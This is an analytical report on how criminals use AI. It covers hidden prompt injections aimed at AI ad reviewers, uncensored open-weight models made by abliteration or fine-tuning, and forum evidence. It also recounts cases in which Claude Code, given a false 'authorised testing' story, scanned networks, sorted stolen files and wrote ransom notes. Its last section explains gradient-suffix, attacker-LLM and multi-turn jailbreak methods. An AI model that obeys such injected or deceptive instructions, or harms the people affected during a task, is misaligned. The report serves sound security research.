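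At least one fraudster appears to have tried prompt injection in earnest. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 separate attempts to use hidden instructions to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 says attackers are "actively" using prompt injection as a weapon, but it knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack fooled an AI ad reviewer in actual use.

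All these searches could miss serious attacks. Khodayari and colleagues and Google looked for familiar phrases, which a careful attacker would avoid. They also searched public web pages, but an attacker targeting a particular company's AI system might use an email or a private document.

### Why forums say little about injection

Hughes and colleagues found no real discussion of successful attacks on companies' chatbots, apart from talk about news stories. They also found no practical discussion of exploiting legitimate businesses' use of LLMs, except for a few conversations about badly written websites that were easy to break into.

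The simplest explanation is that few criminals have found prompt injection worth the effort. Google says that criminals used to consider it exotic and difficult, and that even when they took control of an AI system, it often couldn't reliably carry out harmful actions. This fits the evidence from the web, where most of the people placing injections were website operators with no obvious reason to visit a criminal forum.

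But criminals could also be using prompt injection without creating much of a market for it. Someone who types a jailbreak into a chatbot sees at once whether it worked, and can recommend it or complain about the seller, but an attacker who hides an instruction on a web page may never find out whether a model read it. The instruction may also work only on one company's system, and so be of little use to other forum members. And a fraudster who gets past an ad reviewer can make money from the advertisements, and would only help competitors and defenders by explaining how.

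Some forum members try to influence chatbots' answers without using prompt injection. Hughes and colleagues found them discussing how to get chatbots to mention their companies, mainly by posting on sites that chatbots use as sources. One claimed to own more than 30 per cent of the sources a chatbot used on a particular subject, though this hadn't yet brought in any visitors. Planting favourable material draws on skills in spam and fake accounts that these members already have. Because it doesn't require the model to obey a hidden instruction, a search for prompt injection would miss it.

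The rewards for prompt injection will grow as companies give AI systems more access. Stevens describes an experiment in which researchers used an ordinary-looking code repository to make Anthropic's coding assistant give them access to a developer's computer. The assistant already had permission to run commands, so the researchers didn't need to break into the machine. Google expects attacks of this general kind to become more common and more sophisticated. Hughes and colleagues think new criminal markets are likely to appear once businesses manage to hand whole jobs over to AI agents, which most had not yet done.

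## Open-weight models with their refusals removed

Jailbreaks for mainstream models soon stop working, but an open-weight model with its refusals removed keeps working for as long as anyone has the file. People have published thousands of these uncensored models on ordinary public websites. Most are copies of other uncensored models, and criminal forums mention them surprisingly rarely.

### Why the maker can't take a model back

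ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so when OpenAI fixes a weakness, every user gets the fix. An open-weight model is a file that users can download. Its developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who has the old file can keep using it, alter it and pass it on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says such models can "spread irreversibly on the web".

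Open-weight models are cheap to alter. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200 of computing. Some developers leave harmful topics out of the original training data, hoping that an altered model will have less harmful knowledge to reveal. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, there is evidence that this helps, but techniques for protecting open-weight models are still immature.

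Uncensored models arise in four main ways:

- **Fine-tuning:** someone trains a model further on harmful answers, or on conversations without any refusals.
- **Abliteration:** someone edits the parameters directly, a method that came out of published research.
- **Merging:** someone combines the parameters of several models, at least one of them already uncensored.
- **Compression:** someone stores an uncensored model's parameters less precisely, so that it runs on a cheaper computer.

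### Judging a model by its relatives

Lin and colleagues looked for uncensored models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The site held about 700,000 LLMs in June 2024. Each takes at least ten minutes to install, so installing them one at a time would take more than 13 years. The researchers instead used "guilt by association", inferring whether a model was uncensored from related models.

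For example, one model's page did not mention safeguards, but it showed that the model's maker had started from an uncensored model and trained it on a dataset known to contain harmful material. The new model was therefore probably uncensored too, and it answered 93 per cent of the harmful requests in the researchers' tests.

To do this on a large scale, they collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work). They also collected 1,309 datasets linked to these models. They then built a graph with a point for each model or dataset and arrows from each point to anything made from it. They turned each point's description and listed ancestry into a list of numbers.

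Next they labelled some of the points by hand. They chose 1,218 models whose makers or a directory described them as uncensored, 1,218 whose makers described giving them safety training, and 171 datasets. They used these to train a graph attention network, a kind of neural network that updates each point's numbers using those of its neighbours:

h′ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

Here v is the model being judged, and the sum runs over its neighbours, u. W, a grid of numbers learned in training, transforms each neighbour's list of numbers, hᵤ. The weight αᵥᵤ sets how much each neighbour counts, and the weights add up to 1. If a dataset of harmful answers gets a weight of 0.8 and an ordinary parent model gets 0.2, the result mostly reflects the dataset. The network uses the result to estimate the probability that the model is uncensored, and flags the model if this is more likely than not.

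The network flagged 11,598 of the 17,104 models, or 68 per cent. The researchers had searched for uncensored models, so this isn't the share of uncensored models on Hugging Face as a whole.

When the researchers tested the network on labelled models held back from training, about 99 per cent of the models it flagged had the "uncensored" label. A keyword search classified only 74 per cent of the models correctly, and an LLM that read the descriptions got 85 per cent right. But these were fairly easy cases, since the labels came from what people had openly written about the models. The network probably does worse on models with vague or misleading descriptions. For instance, it wrongly flagged a small Llama model with safety training because the model's page warned about unpredictable answers.

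### How often the flagged models answered

Lin and colleagues then tested 106 models on 55 harmful requests, five from each of 11 categories. The 84 uncensored models answered 69 per cent of the requests on average, and the other 22 answered 23 per cent. For malware the figures were 89 and 30 per cent, and for fraud 79 and 25 per cent. The gap was smallest for adult content, where the figures were 40 and 15 per cent.

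A reply counted as an answer if it contained none of 227 common refusal phrases, so nonsense or an unusually worded refusal could count. To check for this, the researchers had two LLMs score how harmful the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5. Uncensored models averaged just over 4 and the others just under 2. The gap between the two groups is therefore probably real, although nobody tested whether the malware ran.

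The researchers say they confirmed that all 84 models were uncensored, but on average these models still refused nearly a third of the requests. They picked 12 models made in each of the four ways and added the models these came from, instead of sampling at random from everything the network had flagged. As a result, compressed copies made up a much smaller share of the test than of the full list.

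The results for each method show where the refusals disappear:

| How people made the model | Harmful requests answered by the original | Answered by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 21% | 78% |
| Abliteration | 13% | 68% |
| Merging | 62% | 66% |
| Compression | 72% | 68% |

Fine-tuning and abliteration turned models that usually refused into models that usually answered. Merging and compression mostly passed on what was already there.

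### What the headline count contains

Of the 11,598 flagged models, 8,647 are compressed copies and about 740 are merges. Roughly 2,170 were made by fine-tuning or abliteration, so people removed refusals from a model far less often than the total suggests.

The download figures are even less useful as a measure of misuse. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per flagged model, or about 179 million in all, but the ten most popular models account for nearly half of the total. Fewer than 8 per cent of the flagged models had more than 10,000 downloads. Most of the top ten are ordinary general-purpose models, and three versions of one small model, Mistral 7B, had 42.5 million downloads in total. The network flagged these models for their weak or missing safeguards, but people download such models for many reasons.

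The descriptions also suggest that most of these models aren't meant for hacking. Makers described 3,446 as suitable for sexual or other adult role-play, but only 413, less than 4 per cent of the total, as suitable for attacking computer systems. Lin and colleagues treat adult role-play and storytelling as cybercriminal activities. Some of the role-play they found involved child sexual abuse, but erotic fiction about adults is legal in many countries, so counting all of it overstates the link with crime.

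### Two other counts

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay", and by September 2025 had found 8,608 repositories, the folders in which people publish models. Together these had at least 43.1 million downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The number of downloads can also exceed the number of users, because someone who rents a new cloud computer may have to download the same model again.

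Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0 per cent of the requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent, which is close to what Lin and colleagues found. GPT-5 judged the answers, and it agreed with Sokhansanj about whether the model had complied in all but one of 300 samples.

But Sokhansanj's selection favoured large, recent models. The smallest model tested had about 14 billion parameters, while the most common size in the collection was about 8 billion. Many of the requests also had little to do with cybercrime. One asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, to test compliance with Chinese rules.

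*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), the most recent count, covers models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and separates originals from copies.

| Study | Period covered | Total found | Compressed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Up to July 2025 | 11,598 | 8,647 |
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | 8,608 | About half |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,182 | 8,164 |

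The totals are similar partly by chance, because the studies covered different periods and used different definitions. The 10a Labs total consists of 3,471 originals, 547 merges and the compressed copies. GPT-5 sorted the search results and rejected 30 per cent of them as irrelevant, but nobody checked its decisions by hand. Still, Lin and colleagues and 10a Labs both found, using quite different methods, that at least two-thirds of the models were compressed copies.

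Copies make models more available, even though they add no new abilities. 10a Labs argues that compression turns a published model into one that people can easily use. Compressed versions accounted for only about 10 per cent of downloads in Sokhansanj's figures, which seems to contradict this, but those figures cover only Hugging Face. 10a Labs found that 43 per cent of the applications it studied mentioned a popular program for running models at home. That program has its own library of models, so many people may get compressed copies there instead.

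The number of originals has recently grown much faster. In late 2025 a programmer released a free tool that automates abliteration. According to 10a Labs, the number of original uncensored models published each month rose from about 89 before the release to about 338 afterwards. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, says that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. If the proportion of copies among them matches the average that 10a Labs found, only about 1,800 of the 6,000 would be originals.

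More models don't necessarily mean more use. 10a Labs also counted applications on GitHub built on uncensored models. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, but the increase began months before the new tool appeared. Of all the applications, 30 per cent used a single family of models that is easy to install, and a beginner benefits more from one convenient model than from thousands of obscure ones.

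### Who uses them

Lin and colleagues found 32 forum listings, of which 20 advertised applications and 12 gave instructions for running a model at home. Together, the listings mentioned 61 models, about 0.5 per cent of those the network had flagged.

Hughes and colleagues also found little forum discussion of using these models, beyond members pointing newcomers towards them, though some private use may not show up on forums, as Flashpoint argues. In 2024, people who said they had developed a criminal chatbot told a forum that anyone could get similar results from the free model behind it.

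Two studies of applications found different shares of malicious ones. Lin and colleagues read through 229 applications on GitHub and classed only 14 (6 per cent) as malicious, all of them for adult role-play or storytelling. 10a Labs classed 411 of 1,643 (25 per cent) as malicious. Criminal use may have grown between the two studies, but 10a Labs used an LLM to classify the applications and a broader definition, which included content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". It found nine applications dedicated to generating malware. Another 110 mentioned Telegram, where a bot lets people use a model without installing anything.

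Anecdotal evidence also suggests criminal interest. WYSU describes a forum exchange, found by the security company Alice, in which a member who wanted to make scam calls with AI asked how to get round a model's refusals. Another member recommended the automatic abliteration tool. People on at least one criminal forum therefore knew of the tool, but the exchange doesn't show that the scam went ahead.

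Uncensored models also have many lawful uses. A security researcher may need to examine malicious code that a mainstream model refuses to process, and police may want to simulate a terrorist attack to prepare for one. Lin and colleagues found 390 models described as useful for medical advice or anatomy, subjects on which cautious models sometimes refuse reasonable questions. Writers may want violent or sexual scenes, and some people don't want a company to read their conversations. Most of the GitHub applications Lin and colleagues examined had benign purposes.

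The abliteration tool's developer told NPR that models are tools, like search engines, and objected to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask. The developer argued that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. This is a serious argument for letting people run models that no company controls, but it doesn't show that every host should carry models trained to help with crime.

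### What hosting sites do

Lin and colleagues say that Hugging Face enforces its content policy only when users report a model. Of the models the researchers flagged, 1,916 (16.5 per cent) carried a label warning visitors that they were not for all audiences, but the label doesn't remove a model from the site.

Many of the flagged models are ordinary ones, such as Mistral 7B, that have few safeguards but were never meant to cause harm, so the low percentage doesn't show that Hugging Face missed the other 83.5 per cent. To measure how well the site enforces its policy, someone would have to work out which models break it, and they couldn't tell that only from whether a model answers harmful requests.

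Removing a model from one site often leaves copies on others. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the flagged models, or 33 per cent, on at least one of five other hosting sites. Two Chinese sites, OpenCSG and ModelScope, had most of them. ModelScope had 1,670, although Sokhansanj notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there. Some of these may have been ordinary models that the rules allow.

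Most people who make uncensored models publish only one, so banning them individually would achieve little. But 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52 per cent of the compressed copies, which suggests that a host could reduce the supply by acting against a few large accounts. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, though 10a Labs says copies remain elsewhere.

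Banning these accounts would also affect lawful users. One of the three had compressed more than 26,000 models, only 6 per cent of them uncensored, so banning it would remove far more ordinary models than uncensored ones. A host could remove individual models instead, but would have to judge each one. The abliteration tool's developer told NPR of plans to keep the tool available if hosts start removing abliterated models. Anyone with such a tool and the original model can make a new uncensored copy.

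### Weak models and costly computers

The forum members whom Hughes and colleagues studied complained that open-weight models were slow, weak and demanding to run. The models were also "frozen in time", so they never improved.

Tests from 2023 support the complaint about quality. In *Malla*, Lin and colleagues found that two uncensored open models wrote worse malicious code and phishing material than older OpenAI models did. Those open models are now badly out of date.

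By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and that it was six to seven months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In May, Epoch AI had estimated the average gap in general ability at four months.

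GLM-5.3 is therefore roughly as good at these tasks as the best closed models were in early 2026, when many forum members began using Claude for coding. If they found Claude useful then, a similarly capable model without refusals would probably be useful to them too.

Forum members can't necessarily run the best open models. A model stored in the usual way needs about two bytes of memory per parameter, so one with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can provide. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need about 5,600 gigabytes. Even compressed to a quarter of that size, it would need 1,400 gigabytes. 10a Labs found that 41 per cent of uncensored models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which makes them hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.

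Removing refusals may also damage a model. In Sokhansanj's tests, about 3 per cent of the modified models' replies were errors or nonsense, while the unmodified models produced none. Sokhansanj concludes that removing refusals need not make a model less capable. But the tests measured only whether the models complied with unsafe requests, not how well they would write a long program or run a complicated attack.

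The forum members' complaint is therefore still reasonable for someone with an ordinary computer, but much less so for a group that can rent powerful machines or break into a company's. Such a group can run a large open model privately and replace it whenever a better one comes out, though it would still be some months behind anyone using the best closed models. Security researchers told NPR that this delay may help defenders, who can use closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers with open ones discover them.

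## Whether shared methods give criminals new abilities

Forum members talk about AI far more than they describe using it to commit crimes, and they rarely describe doing something with it that they couldn't do before. Anthropic has documented a few criminals who apparently did gain new abilities from its models, but nothing in those cases shows that they needed a prompt or method from a forum to do so.

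### Interest, access, use and gain

Reports on criminal AI often fail to distinguish between interest in a tool, access to it, use of it in crime, and gain from it. People show interest by talking about a tool, but they gain from it only if it lets them do something new, or significantly more of what they already did. A fraudster might read about WormGPT, buy a subscription and have it write a phishing email, yet deceive no more people than with last year's email.

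Interest in AI is the easiest to count. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) searched nine boards of a large English-language darknet forum for 32 AI-related terms. Of about 373,000 posts and comments from 2018 to January 2026, 1,102 (0.3 per cent) contained one. Monthly mentions rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, but 62 per cent of all mentions were on the hacking board. The boards on banks and money laundering, where members discuss carrying out fraud and keeping the proceeds, had only eight mentions over the whole period, compared with about 52 if AI had come up there as often as on the nine boards overall.

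The researchers say that AI "saturates" the boards where members build up knowledge, but even on the hacking board only about 1 per cent of posts and comments mentioned it. They also treat these counts as a measure of adoption, although a mention shows only interest, and a money launderer could use a chatbot every day without mentioning it. Still, fewer people were active on both the hacking and banking boards than expected by chance, so hackers' enthusiasm for AI may spread slowly to the people who carry out fraud.

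Access is harder to measure, but the trade in accounts shows that many people want it. Hughes and colleagues found forum members who kept hitting the usage limits on their AI accounts and were looking for cheap premium ones. These members were clearly using AI, though not necessarily for crime. Some buyers don't get the access they pay for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold supposedly discounted access to Claude. The group secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, stole their login details and sold those to other resellers.

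### Novices and skilled users

Hughes and colleagues use "Dark AI" to mean chatbots that sellers advertise for crime. Forum members discussed these products at length, but mostly to ask for free access or to speculate about the future of hacking. Some excitedly posted conversations in which a chatbot discussed illegal subjects, usually in very general terms. Many reviewers said the chatbots weren't much use. The researchers found no significant evidence that novices had successfully used them to learn to hack or to make working tools.

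They think much of this talk is a way of taking part in hacker culture. Earlier newcomers bought trivial criminal services or installed an operating system popular with hackers, which helped them feel that they belonged but had little to do with committing crimes. A long thread about a criminal chatbot may serve the same purpose.

Members had more success with ordinary chatbots, mainly if they could already program. In 2024 one member described spending an hour trying ten scripts for a routine email task. None worked properly, but ChatGPT then wrote one that worked first time. Another said beginners struggle because people who don't understand code can't tell which part has broken and even have trouble asking the chatbot to fix it. Most of the successes members reported came from their day jobs and hobby projects.

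Some members used LLMs for malware, but they generally reported the same help any programmer gets. Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of an LLM finding a new vulnerability or making malware meaningfully better or harder to detect. When one member posted an AI-assisted way to hide malware from antivirus software, another replied that it would make a security analyst's job much easier.

Even the time savings are uncertain, because people are bad at judging their own productivity. Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment from early 2025 in which experienced software developers expected AI to speed them up but took 19 per cent longer with it. Coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the figure is out of date, but the experiment is still a reason not to take members' own estimates at face value.

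### Spam, romance fraud and bulk content

Forum members adopted AI most clearly in schemes that already depended on doing something cheaply many times. Some earn advertising revenue by filling websites with articles and pushing the sites up Google's rankings. From 2024, many complained that their income was falling, partly because people were asking chatbots instead of searching and partly because Google had begun to put AI summaries above its results. They responded by using LLMs to produce more pages, but still edited much of the text by hand because Google ranks obviously mass-produced pages lower.

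Some romance fraudsters used AI to hold more conversations at once. Others used generated voices and images to make a few conversations more convincing, and some used AI to pass identity checks when opening fake accounts. In early 2025, one member who sold content under an invented identity claimed to answer messages in a cloned voice and occasionally appear on live video with a false face. If the claim is true, AI gave this member a new ability, since no written script could have provided it.

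Other members doubted that many people could make money from such schemes. One guessed that if 5,000 people tried to copy a successful AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail, because the money came from advertising and fake followers rather than the pictures. Members also complained that some lonely people were turning to chatbots for company and that others had become more suspicious. One member advised another, who worked with a real woman, to stress in advertisements that she was real.

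If AI lets a scammer send twice as many messages but people become twice as wary, the scammer may earn no more than before. People still receive twice as many messages, so AI can harm the public without making criminals richer. Hughes and colleagues mostly look at whether AI changes the business of cybercrime, so their finding of little disruption doesn't show that AI does little harm.

The forums the researchers studied also contained little first-hand discussion of using deepfakes to defraud companies, and members mostly talked about news reports. The researchers suspect that more professional groups commit this kind of fraud, and their data largely excludes those groups.

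### January to July 2026

Hughes and colleagues report the first half of 2026 separately because forum members began using Claude for coding in large numbers during that period. Most of the code did ordinary jobs for illegal businesses, such as running a website. Beginners complained that they still couldn't get anything useful without expertise. Complaints about messy, unmaintainable AI-written code also became much more common.

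The researchers call the improvement "a new baseline rather than a gold rush". Members announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. A program is worth less if everyone can produce one, and many reported that software prices were dropping and freelance work was drying up. Some people who discussed their finances were doing low-paid manual work alongside fraud.

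But someone who finishes a program they couldn't have written alone has gained an ability, even if nobody buys it. Members who complained about sales had at least finished a program, and the researchers don't report how many could have done so without AI. Their account of these months is also based on a narrower sample than their earlier findings.

Members used AI agents mostly for dull maintenance and for running bots. They also talked much more about "phone farms", large collections of phones that help bots get round limits on how many accounts one device can have. Writing the bots' messages had become easy, but it was harder to keep social media companies from blocking the accounts.

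### What members of vetted forums thought

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026), the study of 163 threads that Help Net Security described, reached similar conclusions from different data. The security company Flare Systems, where Paquette works, gave the researchers access to its collection of forum posts. Flare's AI search tool returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. The researchers reviewed a summary of each, kept about 1 per cent and analysed those by hand.

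They left out threads about pornographic images, including sexual images made without the subject's consent, because the threads came mainly from low-level forums and seemed peripheral to their question. Their results therefore can't show how AI affects the harassment that Hughes and colleagues consider most urgent.

Dupont and colleagues used a theory of how innovations spread, in which people hear of an innovation, form an opinion of it, decide whether to adopt it, put it into practice, and then keep it or give it up. They concluded that criminals were still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025 and that only a small core had real expertise. The doubts didn't come only from beginners, since the researchers rated 32 per cent of the conversations as highly expert and 40 per cent as showing little technical knowledge.

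Members expressed concerns in about 18 per cent of the coded material, and in half of that they questioned whether AI was much use. Others worried that AI companies would pass their conversations to the police, or that the seller of a criminal AI tool had built in a way to take whatever its customers stole. One experienced member thought that AI had lowered the barrier "a little bit" for scripts and phishing emails, but that good malware still required advanced knowledge. This member also wondered whether they held that view just to protect their own job.

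Both teams found that criminals mostly use mainstream AI products, that specialised criminal chatbots tend to disappoint, and that AI is more promising for scams than for malware. Dupont told Help Net Security that scammers would probably benefit first because most individuals, unlike organisations, don't have AI systems defending them, though he called this "very uncertain".

This agreement is stronger evidence because the two teams studied different kinds of forum. Hughes and colleagues used only forums that anyone can join. At least 73 of the 163 threads that Dupont and colleagues studied came from forums they describe as requiring an invitation or vetting their members. Some of those members were much keener on AI. In March 2025, several members of one forum asked for a dedicated AI section, one calling AI "an integral part of our work", and the administrators created it.

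Some of the opinions in the study may come from security analysts, who pose as criminals on these forums and have to post regularly to be believed. The data also end in July 2025, before the rush to coding assistants.

### Three cases from Anthropic's records

AI companies' records are better evidence of use than forum posts. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. These cases can show what kinds of misuse are possible, but not how often they happen.

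Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a ransomware seller in Britain who comes close to being the successful novice that Hughes and colleagues couldn't find. The seller used Claude to build the ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and sold it in packages for $400 to $1,200. The seller had been active on several criminal forums since at least January 2025. Anthropic concluded that the seller apparently couldn't have written the encryption, or the parts that hide the program from security software, without Claude.

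Anthropic judged the ransomware to be capable but gives no sales figures and names no victims. The seller apparently gained a new ability, but the customers may not have, because they could already buy ransomware from others. The forums helped the seller find customers, but Anthropic doesn't report that the seller learned anything there.

Another person used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude looked for weak points, helped break into networks and sorted the stolen files. It then used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000, but Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

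None of these tasks was new, and the extortionist probably had some experience, since they gave Claude written instructions on how to carry out the attacks. But with Claude, one person could do the work of a team. This supports Rapid7's view that faster routine work matters, particularly searching stolen files for anything valuable.

The instructions also included a cover story that this was authorised security testing. Dupont and colleagues found a forum member recommending a similar excuse in May 2025. The extortionist could have picked it up on a forum, but it is so obvious that they could easily have thought of it themselves.

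In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for political reasons, attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. According to Anthropic, the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The attacker used Claude to help develop and debug an attack on a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, software that runs many websites. The attack worked on at least four sites. In a separate break-in, the attacker stole about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions.

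Hughes and colleagues had found no credible forum account of anything like the WordPress attack. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude or the attacker noticed the weakness, but Claude clearly helped turn it into a working attack. The attacker found the API keys with a purpose-built scanner rather than buying them on a forum.

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summarizes the cyberattacks in Anthropic's report under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Both descriptions can be true. Someone working alone could not carry out an attack that needed five skilled people, so making it feasible for one person gives that person a new ability, even if the attack itself is old.

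Anthropic does not report that a forum supplied the method in any of the three cases. This is only weak evidence that forums didn't matter, because a company can see what someone typed but usually can't see where they learned it. The criminal trade's clearest contribution is access to models, as Anthropic says that other attackers buy stolen API keys from brokers.

Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* reports that Anthropic also analysed a larger group of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3 per cent used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

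Anthropic's figure doesn't necessarily contradict the forum studies, in which malware was a small part of what criminals did with AI, because it covers only accounts that were banned for cyber activity and had enough detail to analyse. A romance scammer wouldn't normally be among them, and a fraudster who used Claude only to write polite emails might never have been banned. The figure also measures use rather than new ability, since many of these people may already have been able to write malware.

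### Whether capable criminals stay silent

The main objection to the forum studies is that capable criminals don't post. One forum member quoted by Hughes and colleagues argued that the successful minority would never want to draw attention to their work, and that a few of the others become gurus and pretend to be successful.

Some capable people do post about their work, though. In 2025 a member of a Russian-speaking forum showed off a system that used Claude to analyse data stolen from people's computers and build a profile of each victim from the websites they visited. Anthropic says the member had advanced data-processing skills. Posting risked attracting investigators, but it could bring status and customers.

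Hughes and colleagues reply that a real advantage would produce a visible secondary market in tools and guides, even if the people who discovered it kept quiet. They looked for AI services that would manage networks of hijacked computers, knock websites offline, or help criminals cash out, and found none for sale and hardly any guides. Sellers like to advertise anything connected with AI, and a member who could show novices a repeatable way to improve would become famous, so finding so little is some evidence that no such method was widely known.

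The argument is weaker for fraud, because Dupont and colleagues found signs of a market on the vetted forums. In May 2025, for example, a seller offered an automated caller that would supposedly talk to victims like a real person and get them to reveal the one-time codes that protect their bank accounts. Nobody tested whether it worked. But if such products appear on vetted forums first, researchers who read only open forums will learn of them late.

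The lack of a market for special AI tools doesn't show that AI is of little benefit to criminals. If an ordinary subscription gives them most of the benefit, nobody can charge much for a special tool. Hughes and colleagues, for example, describe members who asked for AI bots that could browse websites in a human-like way. Others generally told them to use the big AI companies' own agents, which could already do much of this.

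Criminals can also profit from AI without selling anything that looks like AI. The British seller's customers were buying ransomware and did not need to know Claude had written it. The extortionist made demands directly, and selling the method would only have created competitors. By July 2026, forum members had been using coding assistants on a large scale for only about six months, and Hughes and colleagues themselves say criminal innovations usually take a long time to mature.

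Dupont suggested to Help Net Security that researchers track what share of criminal products sellers advertise as powered by AI. He acknowledged that advertising isn't the same as adoption, but thought sellers were unlikely to hide AI because it gives them a competitive advantage. Some buyers don't see AI as an advantage, though, and one seller in his study promoted a hacking tool by assuring customers that AI hadn't written it.

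## How forum methods differ from published attacks

Researchers who attack LLMs usually want to know whether a model can fail at all, while forum members want to get a job done cheaply and soon give up on methods that are slow or unreliable. Published attacks are often more powerful than the jailbreaks people share on forums, but most are harder to use, and their success rates are a poor measure of how much they would help a criminal.

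### Kinds of published attack

Some attacks use software to search for text that makes a model comply. In 2023 Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known one, which adds a string of characters to the end of a harmful request. The software improves the string step by step using gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the model's answer. Calculating gradients requires the model's parameters, so the search runs only on open-weight models, though a string that works on an open model sometimes also works on a closed one.

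Other attacks use a second LLM, which writes a request, reads the target's refusal, and rewords the request until the target answers. This requires only ordinary access to the target. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) found that this took a few dozen requests on several models of the time, while gradient search took orders of magnitude more.

Attacks can also take place over a long conversation in which no single message looks harmful enough to refuse. Sophos has seen forum members use similar gradual persuasion.

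Researchers also fine-tune models on harmful answers to see how easily this undoes the safety training. Criminals don't have to do the fine-tuning themselves, because they can download models that other people have already altered.

### Aims, access and cost

A jailbreak that works on many kinds of harmful request is a more important research result, because it reveals a general weakness. A romance scammer needs only persuasive messages, and can often get those without a jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members mostly discussed how to fit AI into a way of making money, and rarely asked for prompts to help with particular technical steps of a crime.

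In *Malla*, Lin and colleagues assumed that people who run criminal AI services have no more access to commercial models than ordinary users do. Under that assumption, they cannot calculate gradients for ChatGPT or Claude. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) warns that gradient attacks may be resource-intensive and unrealistic where access is restricted. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets its parameters, but has little reason to look for a way past its refusals when uncensored versions are free.

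Researchers often measure the resources an attack needs by counting its requests, and leave out the time they spent building it. A forum member has to pay for the requests and find time to build the attack. In 2025 one member, discussing ordinary coding, joked that giving an AI free rein would use up their API credits within a day. An attack that sends hundreds of suspicious requests also risks getting the account banned.

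Criminals can also use ready-made scripts instead of new methods, and Hughes and colleagues think the scripts may be cheaper. But AI tools can sometimes be cheaper than traditional malware. Lin and colleagues found criminal chatbots priced at $5 to $199 when traditional malware sellers charged $399, though the chatbots' code was often useless.

A researcher can count an attack as successful once an evaluator judges the model's answer harmful. A criminal also needs the malware the model writes to run on a victim's computer, or the message it writes to persuade somebody to pay. In late 2025, one forum member hesitated to use an attack because they weren't sure how well it would work in practice.

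A published attack only has to work long enough for the researchers to test it. If the developer blocks it a month later, the finding about the older model is still true. A scammer needs a method that works for as long as the scam runs, and forum jailbreaks rarely last that long.

### Why a high success rate may mean little help

The simplest way to calculate an attack success rate is to search each answer for common refusal phrases and count everything else as a success. Suppose a researcher sends a model 100 harmful requests. The model refuses 20 and answers 80, but only 20 of those answers are usable, and the other 60 are vague, wrong or off topic.

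- Requests not refused: 80 ÷ 100 = 80 per cent
- Requests with a usable answer: 20 ÷ 100 = 20 per cent
- Answers that are usable: 20 ÷ 80 = 25 per cent

A researcher could report a success rate of 80 per cent when only 20 per cent of requests got useful help. Only one in four of the answers counted as successes would then be useful. This matters most to a novice, who has to work out which answers are good, whereas an expert can spot the bad ones and ask again.

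Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found this problem in published research. One paper had reported a 43 per cent success rate against GPT-4 just by translating requests into a language with few speakers, and it printed the beginning of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, they got full answers that were mostly empty or incoherent and contained nothing anyone could act on.

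Their alternative, StrongREJECT, uses an LLM to decide whether an answer is a refusal and to rate how specific and convincing it is. It converts the two ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and combines them:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

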